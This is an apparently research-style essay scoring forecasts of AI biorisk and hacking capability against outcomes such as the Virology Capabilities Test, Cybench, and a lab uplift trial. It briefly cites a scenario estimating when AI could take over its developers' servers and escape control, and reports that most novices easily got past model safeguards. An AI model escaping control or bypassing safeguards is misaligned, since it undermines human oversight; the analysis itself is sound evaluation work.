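The experts forecast performance on the VCT itself, so their dates were wrong regardless of how useful the test is. The 1.5% estimate, however, depends on how much a model's good answers help someone working in a laboratory.

One objection is that a beginner may never get far enough to ask a VCT question. The questions describe the experiment, the result and the problem in a specialist's terms, and a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and then carry out the advice by hand. SecureBio accepts part of this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without experienced help. AI Frontiers adds that many questions come from problems the contributors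 had in their own work, and calls the test a reasonable proxy for useful ability.

The reply is convincing if beginners fail for lack of expert advice. If most of them fail before they reach the hard questions, or because of clumsy technique, better answers to those questions won't change how many succeed. SecureBio had no laboratory evidence on this when it published the test, and said follow-up studies would look for it. In the first large trial, novices with LLMs did no better than novices without them.

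A doubled test score is a poor guide to how many people will finish a project, because most could still fail. Suppose a project runs into five hard problems and one wrong answer ends it. An adviser who is right 22% of the time gets the project through all five about 0.05% of the time. One who is right 44% of the time does so about 1.6% of the time, which is 32 times as often. Real researchers can try again after a wrong answer, so the true odds would be better with either adviser.

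People who use the VCT tend to make modest claims for it. *Beam Model Technical Report* says that it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. Anthropic reports Claude's progress on the test, then says that judging the risk takes more than quiz results. The VCT may still be one of the better tests available. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that public benchmarks like it are the only biological evaluations in use whose results outsiders can clearly interpret, because outsiders can usually look at example questions.

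Working virologists were also slow to adopt LLMs. SecureBio asked some of its participants whether an LLM that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But all of them said they did not currently use LLMs in their work.

The survey's other results are another reason to be careful with the 1.5%. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if half of non-experts could synthesize influenza virus, slightly lower than the 1.5% for a good result on a written test. With 46 experts, the difference may be noise, but the first scenario ought to be far more alarming, because it would be an enormous change in what people can really do. The experts may have taken each scenario as a sign that AI had become dangerous in general, and so given much the same answer to all of them. Or they may have thought that the risk was limited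 in either case because few people want to cause an epidemic.

Righetti, a co-author of the survey, built a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups that starts from laboratory ability instead of a test score. He supposes that AI lets a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce workable attack plans. The number of people who could engineer a virus without being stopped then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% for those two chances.

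His estimates are close to the survey's but aren't independent of it, because he drew partly on forecasting data that the Institute helped to collect. They are also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. AI Frontiers goes much further, concluding that public models with virology skills raise the risk by "orders of magnitude". Its argument compares a few hundred graduates of top virology programs with the hundreds of millions of people who can use an LLM. This treats access to a model as equivalent to having the skill, which the written test can't establish.

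### What safeguards would change

The experts thought that most of the added risk was avoidable. In the influenza scenario, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place. AI companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving dangerous help. Major economies would have to make screening compulsory for companies that produce synthetic DNA and RNA.

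Taking the medians at face value, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3%, and the measures remove 0.85 points, about nine tenths of the increase. Keeping the weights private matters because anyone who can download a model can retrain it to remove its protections. Screening can stop an order regardless of which model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

This part of the survey asked the experts to assume that AI had already given people the practical ability, so its results depend on governments and companies adopting the measures and not on the VCT. When the survey came out, companies that synthesize DNA had no legal duty to screen the sequences they received, according to TIME, so the 0.4% estimate assumed a law that did not yet exist.

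## The 2025 forecasts of hacking scores and developers' risk levels

While the Forecasting Research Institute was questioning biologists, AI Digest was asking the public how well AI would hack by the end of 2025. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open to anyone. People could skip any question, and 345 of the 421 participants forecast the top score on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks.

This mostly junior group expected fast progress, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would be extremely bad for humanity. If the biologists forecast dates that were too late because they hadn't followed AI closely, this group should have done better. It did on most tests, but its median forecast for hacking was 20 points too low.

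The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, when people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3 and reported large gains in mathematics and programming. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the later forecasts were generally higher. Later respondents still had to guess what o3 meant for hacking, because nobody had published a Cybench score for it even by May 2025.

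### How Cybench works

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took its 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In these contests, teams attack deliberately flawed software to obtain a secret string of text, the flag. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics and other common types of hacking problem. An AI system passes a task only if it submits the right flag, and gets no credit for coming close.

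Competition records also give the fastest human team's time on each task, a measure of difficulty that ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

In the unguided setting, which the survey used, the model gets a description of the task, the files and a computer to work on, and has to find its own way to the flag. In the guided setting, the researchers break the task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and put them to the model one at a time. Guidance helped less than one might expect. It raised GPT-4o from 12.5% to 17.5% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 15%. (Each task is worth 2.5 points, so these are differences of two tasks and one.)

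That 17.5%, or seven of 40 tasks, was the best unguided score in the paper's main comparison in August 2024. No model working unguided solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. This was a good reason for caution, since a model scoring 80% would have to solve tasks that had taken the fastest teams hours.

### The miss on hacking

The AI Digest told participants that the best score so far was 35%, from a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, a gain of 27 points, but the top score rose 47 points, to 82%.

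The 35% baseline was already out of date. Binksmith and colleagues learned afterwards that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. If participants had known this and still expected a gain of 27 points, their median forecast would have been 72%, and it would have been off by half as much.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that participants wrote and suggested two other causes. Some participants noted that the test was hard but didn't work out what the existing trend implied. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would bring scrutiny. That was reasonable to consider, since the question was about the highest known score, but a company published the decisive result itself.

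The 82% comes from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on testing a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks, omitting one because of infrastructure and time constraints. In Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the result as 32 correct out of 39. The omission hardly matters, since the score would be 80% if the model had failed the missing task and 82.5% if it had solved it. Omitting more tasks can have a larger effect. A summary of Anthropic's later results, also titled *Cybench*, puts the same model at 89% on a subset of 35 tasks.

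The number of attempts is a bigger problem for the comparison. According to Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction-market copy of the survey question, a model could have up to ten attempts at each task, as long as the computing cost no more than the wages of people doing the same work. Anthropic's 82% is the average success rate for a single attempt. In its account of testing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic says that repeated runs produced impressive results even from models several generations old. The best score under the survey's rules at the end of 2025 was therefore probably above 82%, which would mean the panel's forecast was more than 20 points too low.

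However, a model trained in 2025 may have seen some of the answers, because Zhang and colleagues had put the tasks and their solutions online and the competitions had published detailed write-ups. The rules allowed the organizers to adjust or reject a score for that reason, but they accepted this one.

The panel was also unlucky in the timing of Opus 4.5's release. Sonnet 4.5, released two months before Opus 4.5, had scored 60% on the same tasks in single attempts. If Anthropic had waited until January 2026 to release Opus 4.5, the panel's forecast of 62% might have looked quite good, although ten attempts would have raised Sonnet's score too.

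### The same panel on other tests

The survey asked about four other tests, which help show whether the panel was too cautious about AI in general or only about hacking. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning engineering problems, on which a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has models fix problems in real software projects, OSWorld has them do everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems. The last column of the table shows how often participants' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

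| Test | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |

The panel's forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and about 13 points too low on OSWorld. Its Cybench forecast was the worst by a clear margin, and its ranges also did worst on that test. If the panel had expected too little of AI in general, its forecasts would have been too low on every test, so a mistake specific to hacking is more likely. However, one of the five tests had to have the worst forecast, even if the panel was no worse at forecasting hacking than other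 skills.

The near-exact results are less impressive than they look. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The organizers got the accurate 40% by pooling these two groups, whose errors were in opposite directions. The RE-Bench outcome is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

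Some individuals did much better than the median on Cybench, including three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and expects it to be fast. But the same three did worst on tests where progress was slower than they had expected, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench. Their Cybench results therefore seem to reflect high expectations for AI in general more than special insight into hacking. Cotra, who came third overall, says she overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath.

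Forecasters' general views about AI were a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the five tests than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### A formula and a scenario

Two other groups forecast Cybench scores for the same date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made their forecast in February 2025, using statistics instead of a panel, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The work came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, a research training programme.

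Their method has two steps. The first uses Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one, which gives each model a rating like a chess player's. Among the best models of their day, the rating z rises roughly in a straight line with the release date t:

z = ct + d

The second step turns the rating into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

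The curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle, which is how scores on many tests have changed over time. The researchers estimated a and b from models they had run on Cybench themselves. To predict the top score in January 2026, they extended the straight line to that date and put the resulting rating into the curve.

They first checked the method on older data from six other tests, using earlier models' scores to predict later ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from dates. Some of these checks looked only two months ahead, so they are little evidence of how accurate a forecast for a year ahead would be.

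The result depends on elicitation, the effort put into improving a model's performance with better prompts, tools and extra computing. Pimpale and colleagues predicted 55% for a simple program that lets the model run commands and edit files, and 66% for the best publicly reported set-ups. Anthropic got 82% testing its own model with its own tools, so the fairer comparison is with the 66% forecast, which was 16 points too low.

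The forecasters had warned that their trend might be too slow if "reasoning" models, which spend more computing on working through a problem before they answer, sped up progress. Almost all their data came from models built before o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind. Their best guess was that a model would solve 90% of the 40 tasks in December 2026, with a 95% range starting in April 2026. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 tasks in Anthropic's subset. That is 87.5% of the full 40 even if it would have failed the other five, and 90% if it could solve one of them.

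The formula and the survey panel made very similar mistakes. For SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave 87% and the panel 88%, and both were too high. For Cybench they gave 66% and 62%, and both were much too low. This weakens one of Epoch AI's explanations for the Cybench miss, that people failed to extrapolate the trend. Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate it, carefully, and got only 4 points closer. (The formula did much worse than the panel on RE-Bench, where it predicted 0.73 from results that the testers had made little effort to maximize.)

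The closest forecast came from Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which describes a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. Dean estimated that the leading American company's best model could score 40% on Cybench in December 2024, and predicted 80% for December 2025 and 100% for December 2026. He also fitted an S-shaped curve, but directly to the Cybench scores.

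| Forecast | When made | Prediction for the end of 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest panel, median | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 62% | Best known score, up to ten attempts |
| Pimpale and colleagues, low | Feb 2025 | 55% | Simple set-up |
| Pimpale and colleagues, high | Feb 2025 | 66% | Best public set-ups |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | 80% | Best internal model, up to ten attempts |
| Outcome | Nov 2025 | 82% | Released model, one attempt, 39 tasks |

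Dean's forecast was 2 points below the 82% that a released model scored, but he probably missed by more than that. He was predicting what a company's best internal model could do in ten attempts, and he expected internal models to be ahead of public ones. The released model needed only one attempt, so the score he was trying to predict must have been higher than 82%, unless the extra attempts would have exceeded his cost limit. He also had at least two and a half months more information than anyone in the survey. Even so, his was the only forecast in the table that came close to what happened.

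### The hacking horizon

Test scores can't go above 100%, so Dean also forecast what he calls a hacking horizon. This is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top team of five professionals would need. His figures were 10 minutes for December 2024, 50 minutes for December 2025 and 5 hours for December 2026.

Dean derived the horizon from Cybench with two rough adjustments. Competition tasks are unusually well defined, so he assumed a model would have to solve nearly all of them at a given length to solve half of real hacking tasks of that length. Organizers also choose tasks they know are solvable, while a real team may first try several approaches that fail, so he guessed that real tasks take five times as long. A model that can solve every Cybench task, including the one that took 25 hours, gets a horizon of 25 / 5 = 5 hours.

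Both adjustments are judgement calls, and neither can be checked against Cybench scores. If real tasks took ten times as long as competition tasks, instead of five times, every horizon would halve.

For the later figures, after Cybench can no longer measure progress, Dean also assumed that the horizon depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, that speedup rises from 2 times in December 2026 to 1,000 times a year later. The horizon then grows from 5 hours to 200,000 hours, doubling about every 24 days, compared with about every five months between 2024 and 2025. The accuracy of his Cybench forecast is some evidence for the slower growth up to 2026, but almost none for the much faster growth afterwards.

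Dean needed the long horizons to judge when AI might escape its developers' control. In January 2025 he polled ten people at an AI security workshop on how capable an AI would have to be to take over the well-defended servers it runs on. Their answer was a horizon of about 271 days, which AI reaches around October 2027 in the scenario.

### OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest also asked participants for the probability that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025. Under the framework it adopted in 2023, OpenAI rated its own models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before taking any safeguards into account.

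| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Void | none |

The three scores average about 0.26, a little worse than always forecasting 50%. This doesn't show that the panel knew nothing. If the three events had been unrelated and the panel's probabilities exactly right, there would have been a 12% chance of all three happening (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65).

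The three rises were also related, since one company decided all three ratings. In the extreme case, where a less likely rise never happens without the more likely ones, all three would happen together 30% of the time. An outcome with a chance between 12% and 30% is only weak evidence that the forecasts were poor.

Two of the ratings rose within weeks of the survey closing. OpenAI's o3-mini reached medium for autonomy, which covers a model's ability to act and adapt without human help. Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, reached medium for hacking. It solved 70% of OpenAI's own professional-level capture-the-flag hacking tasks, while o1 had solved 23%.

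Then, in April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework. The new version tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, so the survey's question about persuasion lapsed. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the category that the survey had asked about. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they expected to declare that question ambiguous as well.

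The final results count it as a "yes", which makes a large difference to the panel's record. Without the question, the average Brier score is 0.14, clearly better than guessing. The choice between the scores with and without the question depends on whether a rating under the new framework is close enough to one under the old.

OpenAI first applied the high rating for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It called the rating a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Epoch AI says a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to meet the old definition of high risk. Under that definition, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known one. Many participants had doubted that models would give non-experts that much help, and Epoch AI concludes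 that they were wrong.

A precautionary rating can't fully support that conclusion. A company may raise a rating because its tests show that a model is dangerous, or because they can no longer show that it is safe. Suppose a company raises the rating as soon as it sees a one-in-five chance that a model is dangerous. If its estimates are accurate, about four in five of the models that only just qualify will not be dangerous. This policy may be wise, but it means the participants could be wrong about what OpenAI would announce and still be right about what novices could do.

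Developers' risk ratings also do not always rise with test scores. In the month that o3 matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI reported that the model was below the high threshold in every category. The company accepted that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal.

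Anthropic similarly concluded in its system card for Opus 4.5, the model that scored 82% on Cybench, that the model's hacking abilities were not catastrophically risky. It had set no formal danger threshold for hacking, because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

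## The laboratory trial in which forecasters expected too much

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary rating in July 2025, the company lacked definitive evidence on whether AI could help novices cause serious biological harm. A trial on a narrower question was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks to test whether LLMs help beginners with the practical skills involved in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier hands-on studies of this kind had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time.

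### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, about half of them studied a biological subject, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the internet and LLMs, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone took a short course on using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

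The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, which had matched the top virologists on the VCT that April. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do without those restrictions.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two further tasks tested accurate pipetting and RNA measurement. Participants got a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

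The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, because someone who fails any one of them can't make a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, LLMs could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the headline result would have been a small benefit.

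The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its designers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant 12% of the AI group succeeding. By the usual formula, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

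Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks. Their statistical model treats the effects of LLMs on the different tasks as related but not identical, and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect on such a task is positive. The pooled estimate is the better guide to the size of the effect, but it deserves less trust than one from an analysis planned in advance, because the researchers added this analysis afterwards.

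Two other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the other group, and it had a larger share of people reach the stage in question for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also passed the earlier ones.

We can't tell from the trial how either group would have done outside it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made the work easier than it would be for someone working alone. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. We don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, according to a post that Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026), an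 organization that evaluates AI models.

### What the forecasters expected

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Parry and colleagues then collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

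| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Chance in a small sample can't plausibly explain how far off these forecasts were. If 27% of such novices could finish with LLMs, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%. The trial is strong evidence that the typical forecast for the AI group was too high, but only weak evidence on whether LLMs helped a little.

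The superforecasters came closest to both success rates. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest proportional benefit from LLMs, about 1.3 times, and that is close to the trial's pooled estimate. Their big mistake was about novices, whom they expected to do more than four times as well as they did with the internet alone. (A ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of everyone's ratios, so I wouldn't lean on this hard.)

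The evidence that the groups really differed is also thin. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else and superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences reached the usual 5% threshold:

| Comparison | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists against everyone else | p = 0.179 | p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters against all experts | p = 0.727 | p = 0.239 |

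These were t-tests, which compare averages, so a few very high answers can hide a difference between medians. The researchers also redrew the panel many times at random from its own members, to see how much the ranking depended on who was in it. In more than 75% of the redraws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. That order is therefore more likely than not, but the evidence is well short of the usual statistical standard.

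Another problem, which a larger panel wouldn't solve, is that all 77 people were forecasting the same trial, and it produced a low number. Anyone who tends to give low numbers would have looked good here, just as the superforecasters' low forecasts looked bad in 2022, when AI scores came out high.

### Where the plan failed

The next table compares the success rates the designers assumed when choosing the size of the trial with the actual rates, and shows which task accounted for most of the shortfall. The actual rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper.

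| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with LLMs | Actual, internet only | Actual, with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The table doesn't fit very well with the explanation that LLMs can supply information but not manual skill. Growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by practising beside a mentor, yet more than half the novices managed it, and the gain with LLMs was larger than planned. The largest shortfall was in assembling DNA, where participants had to work out on a screen which materials they needed before they could start.

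People with LLMs made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little chance of noticing these errors.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague) published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They conclude that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also show that the models of 2026 gave more accurate advice. If they are right, the disappointing result was partly due to the models used in the trial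 and may not hold for newer ones.

The participants' habits also mattered. On the chat services for which the researchers had data, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But people who used LLMs more were not clearly better at growing cells, so using them more would probably not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that an LLM would have made a difference.

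### How the panel revised its forecasts

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the panel the results and asked again. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but some of that agreement may be conformity, because respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts.

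People cut their forecasts of what novices could do in a laboratory by much more than they cut the risk of an outbreak. Their answers about imaginary future trials help to explain why. Respondents considered a repeat of the trial with newer models and said what the risk would be if it came out in various ways:

| Novices completing the core tasks | Median outbreak risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
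| 25% with LLMs, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

So a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. The three points lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to zero successes gives a risk of about 0.2%. On this reading, most of the 0.3% doesn't come from novices who can complete these tasks. That's reasonable, since the question also covers accidental releases, and trained people can cause an outbreak without an LLM. It also means that no result from a trial of novices could have lowered the estimate much.

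The panel started at 0.3%, the same risk the earlier experts had given before AI matched the top virologists. Those experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI did match them, while the new panel gave only 0.7% even for a fivefold uplift in a real laboratory.

This suggests that forecasters stopped treating the written test as a sign of danger once AI had passed it. The two panels' similar estimates based on practical ability support this interpretation. The old panel put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could synthesize influenza virus, and the new one put it at 1.3% if half of the novices completed the core tasks. The panels seem to have roughly agreed about how dangerous capable novices would be, but not about whether a test score showed that novices were capable.

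I can't claim more than that, because the two panels had different members. The new panel included 30 superforecasters, while the old medians are for experts alone.

The panel's forecasts for a repeat of the trial were cautious. The median respondent expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would put the result at least 3 percentage points away in more than a third of repeats.

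The 7% forecast could also plausibly be much too low. The share of people who complete all three tasks can't exceed the share who complete any one of them, and the lowest of those shares in the AI group was 16%, for assembling DNA. If newer models gave such good advice that everyone succeeded at that task, and nothing else changed, the limit would rise to 18%, the success rate for producing the virus. The actual rate would be lower, but it could easily be twice what the panel expected. The respondents made their forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their evidence that the advice had improved.

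### Large gains at the computer

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their paper, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that LLMs help biology novices a great deal. The study, from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, tested people on eight sets of problems that they could do entirely at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

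According to the abstract, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was roughly three and a half times as high, at just over 17% compared with about 5%, which is still a very large effect. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

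People in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory. Chance probably can't explain it either. The computer study was small (ten people did all the written tests and 47 did the programming problems), but its effect is too large to be noise, and the laboratory trial's pooled estimate makes an effect of that size on a typical task unlikely.

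Uplift is measured against what people can do without LLMs, and the internet helped those people much less in the computer study than in the laboratory. Novices without LLMs did little better than guessing on the VCT because it leaves out questions that a web search can answer. In the laboratory, people without LLMs could watch somebody perform a technique on YouTube.

The computer tasks also let novices hand most of the work to a model. They could pass it a question already written in a specialist's terms and copy down the reply. That would often have been the best strategy, because models working alone beat novices working with models on most of the tests. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% and the novices using them scored 25%. In a laboratory, novices have to work out what to ask, and a bad answer can waste days of work rather than lose them one mark.

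One result from the computer study fits this account. On a long virology problem, novices with LLMs scored 53% and novices without them 58%, which amounts to no difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the LLMs could no longer help by finding it. (They had also left out part of the instructions by accident, and some models refused to answer, so this exception is shaky.)

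The two studies therefore measured different things, and both can be right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The computer study is still a reason for concern despite the laboratory result, because almost 90% of its participants with LLMs reported no difficulty in getting past the safeguards on ordinary models.

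### No repeat so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial or another trial of similar size. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice that older and newer models give, but they didn't test new participants in a laboratory. Active Site says it is committed to running the trial again.

Righetti wants such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million. By his figures, two well-known biology tests, the VCT and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks finding good staff is a harder problem than cost, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

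The models have improved a good deal since then. O3 scored 43.8% on the VCT in April 2025, and by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. There is still no result to compare with the panel's forecast that 7% of novices would succeed with the models of 2026.

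## 2026: hacking tests, attacks and losses against the forecasts

Hacking tests are much quicker to repeat than laboratory trials. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed four days to test a new OpenAI model on its hardest simulated network, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. There was therefore plenty of evidence in 2026 to check hacking forecasts against, and test results were mostly higher than people had expected. Forecasts about real attacks and losses are harder to score, and most haven't clearly proved wrong.

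### How AISI measures a hacking horizon

AISI tests models on a set of self-contained tasks that require finding a weakness in a system and exploiting it. Each task has an estimate of how long a human security expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, explains that the institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Each model attempts all the tasks, and its success rate usually falls as they get longer. Like Dean's hacking horizon, AISI's time horizon is the task length at which a model reaches a given success rate, but AISI mostly uses 80% instead of 50%.

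A simple curve shows how this works. Let t be the time an expert needs for a task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The success rate is 80% where (t/h)^b = 0.25, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

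Testers find h and b by fitting the curve to a model's successes and failures. If a model almost never fails, they can't determine its horizon this way, because the horizon could be slightly or much longer than the longest task.

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, was 16 minutes at 80% success. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the set and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps the budget fixed to compare old models with new ones, though it knows that recent models would do better with a larger one.

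### A trend that kept getting steeper

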